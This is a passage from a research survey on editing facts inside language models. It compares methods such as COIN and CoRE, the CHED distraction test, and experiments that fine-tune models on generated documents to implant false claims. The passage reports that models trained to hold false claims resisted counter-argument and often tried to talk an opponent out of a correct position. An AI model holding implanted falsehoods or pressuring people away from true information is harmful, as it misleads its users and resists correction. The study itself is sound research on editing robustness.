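Training on a large amount of varied text can also produce edits that persist when the model is challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the much larger Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents about a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The trained model mostly kept to the claim, unless the claim contradicted basic science or history. Claims introduced with AlphaEdit or persuasive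 system prompts held up much worse. When they repeated the training on Qwen3-32B and told the model to question its beliefs, it changed its position partway through its reasoning at most about 10 per cent of the time.

### Would one remedy cure both failures?

When an edit replaces an old fact, both failures depend on whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. Let the margin be the logarithm of the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old answer's, so the new answer is more probable when the margin is positive. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

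| Failure | Margin after bare question | Margin with text in front |
|---|---|---|
| Context reliance | −1 | 4 |
| Distraction | 2 | −1 |

Making predictions independent of earlier text closes the gap in each row, but both margins could still be negative. The training therefore also has to favour the new answer, as it does in both COIN and CoRE. Independence isn't strictly necessary, because adding 2 to every margin would make all four positive without changing the gaps.

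Both methods try to make the edited fact independent of surrounding text, but they train on different text. COIN aligns the model's predictions from long and short stretches of the editing passage, while CoRE aligns the model's internal states after sentences about the old and new answers. COIN therefore doesn't train the model on distracting text from outside the passage, and CoRE doesn't train it on facts that depend on a passage. Neither paper reports the other's test, so any claim that one method also helps with the failure the other targets is conjecture.

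The two failures can also affect different facts. The failure CHED tests can occur only when the model has an old answer that text can bring back, and for many details in editing passages it has none. An unedited model is unlikely to have a firm answer about how long the organist Maurice Le Boucher has played, for example. Both failures could affect Marek Edelman's place of work. The passage says London, but the real Edelman stayed in Poland, and a sentence about hospitals in Warsaw might bring back the old answer. Researchers could ask where Edelman works with no text before the question, after the start of the passage, and after the Warsaw sentence. They could compare models edited with COIN, with CoRE, and with both.

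Varied training text is another candidate. Training on reworded and reordered biographies made it easier for models to recall facts without their usual context, and training on varied documents made it hard to argue models out of false claims. But these results come from separate experiments on very different models, and the false-claim experiment used 40,000 documents per claim, far more than an ordinary edit uses.

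### The cost of ignoring the prompt

The text before a question sometimes contains newer information that the model should use. If a prompt includes a recent report that Michael Jordan has given up soccer for golf, the model should answer "golf", but a model that made the same prediction whatever came before would still answer "soccer". CHED has no prompts with newer facts, so a high score doesn't show whether an editor only makes the model resist distraction or also makes it ignore useful information.

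Park and colleagues argue that CoRE makes the model more selective about context rather than making it ignore context. They counted how often a word linked to the old or new answer received more attention than any other word in the sentence. For words linked to the old answer, the share fell from 61.8 per cent in the unedited Llama3 to 57.8 after CoRE, and for words linked to the new answer it rose from 67.1 to 68.8. These changes are small, and plain MEMIT produced the same pattern, with 59.1 and 68.5. The two methods differed only when the text came as a user's message, in which case CoRE reduced attention to words linked to the old answer while MEMIT slightly increased it. The tests covered only words that favour one of the two known answers, not prompts that supply a third.

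When a coherent paragraph contradicts a fact stored in an unedited model, the model almost always follows the paragraph, according to *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). This is why a user can correct an outdated model by pasting in new text. *PromptCD* (2026) found that such corrections work less well on larger or more heavily trained models, which are more likely to keep giving the stored fact.

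The models that Slocum and colleagues trained, which had the most robust edits, showed this stubbornness by often trying to talk their opponent out of a correct position. SAKE and MEGA might have a similar problem, since they push towards the edited answer whenever a prompt is about the fact. Their tests against doubt don't include true updates, so they don't check for it.

Editing can also change how a model weighs documents about unedited facts. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then asked about other facts, each time supplying a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent to 45.4 after MEMIT and 47.1 after LoRA. LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged, so the usual checks on general knowledge can miss this kind of damage. LoRA typically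 made the model rely on documents less, and MEMIT made it rely on them slightly more. Neither editor trains for independence from context, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm COIN or CoRE would do.

Anand ran a more controlled test with four kinds of text: text that agrees with the model's memory, reports a genuine update, makes a false claim, or backs that false claim with unsupported authority. The same design would work for edited facts. After the Jordan edit, the model should keep "soccer" when the text only mentions FIBA or falsely says the sport is basketball, and switch to "golf" when the text reports a real change. An average over all these prompts would hide an editor's losses on the true updates if the editor gained equally on the false claims.
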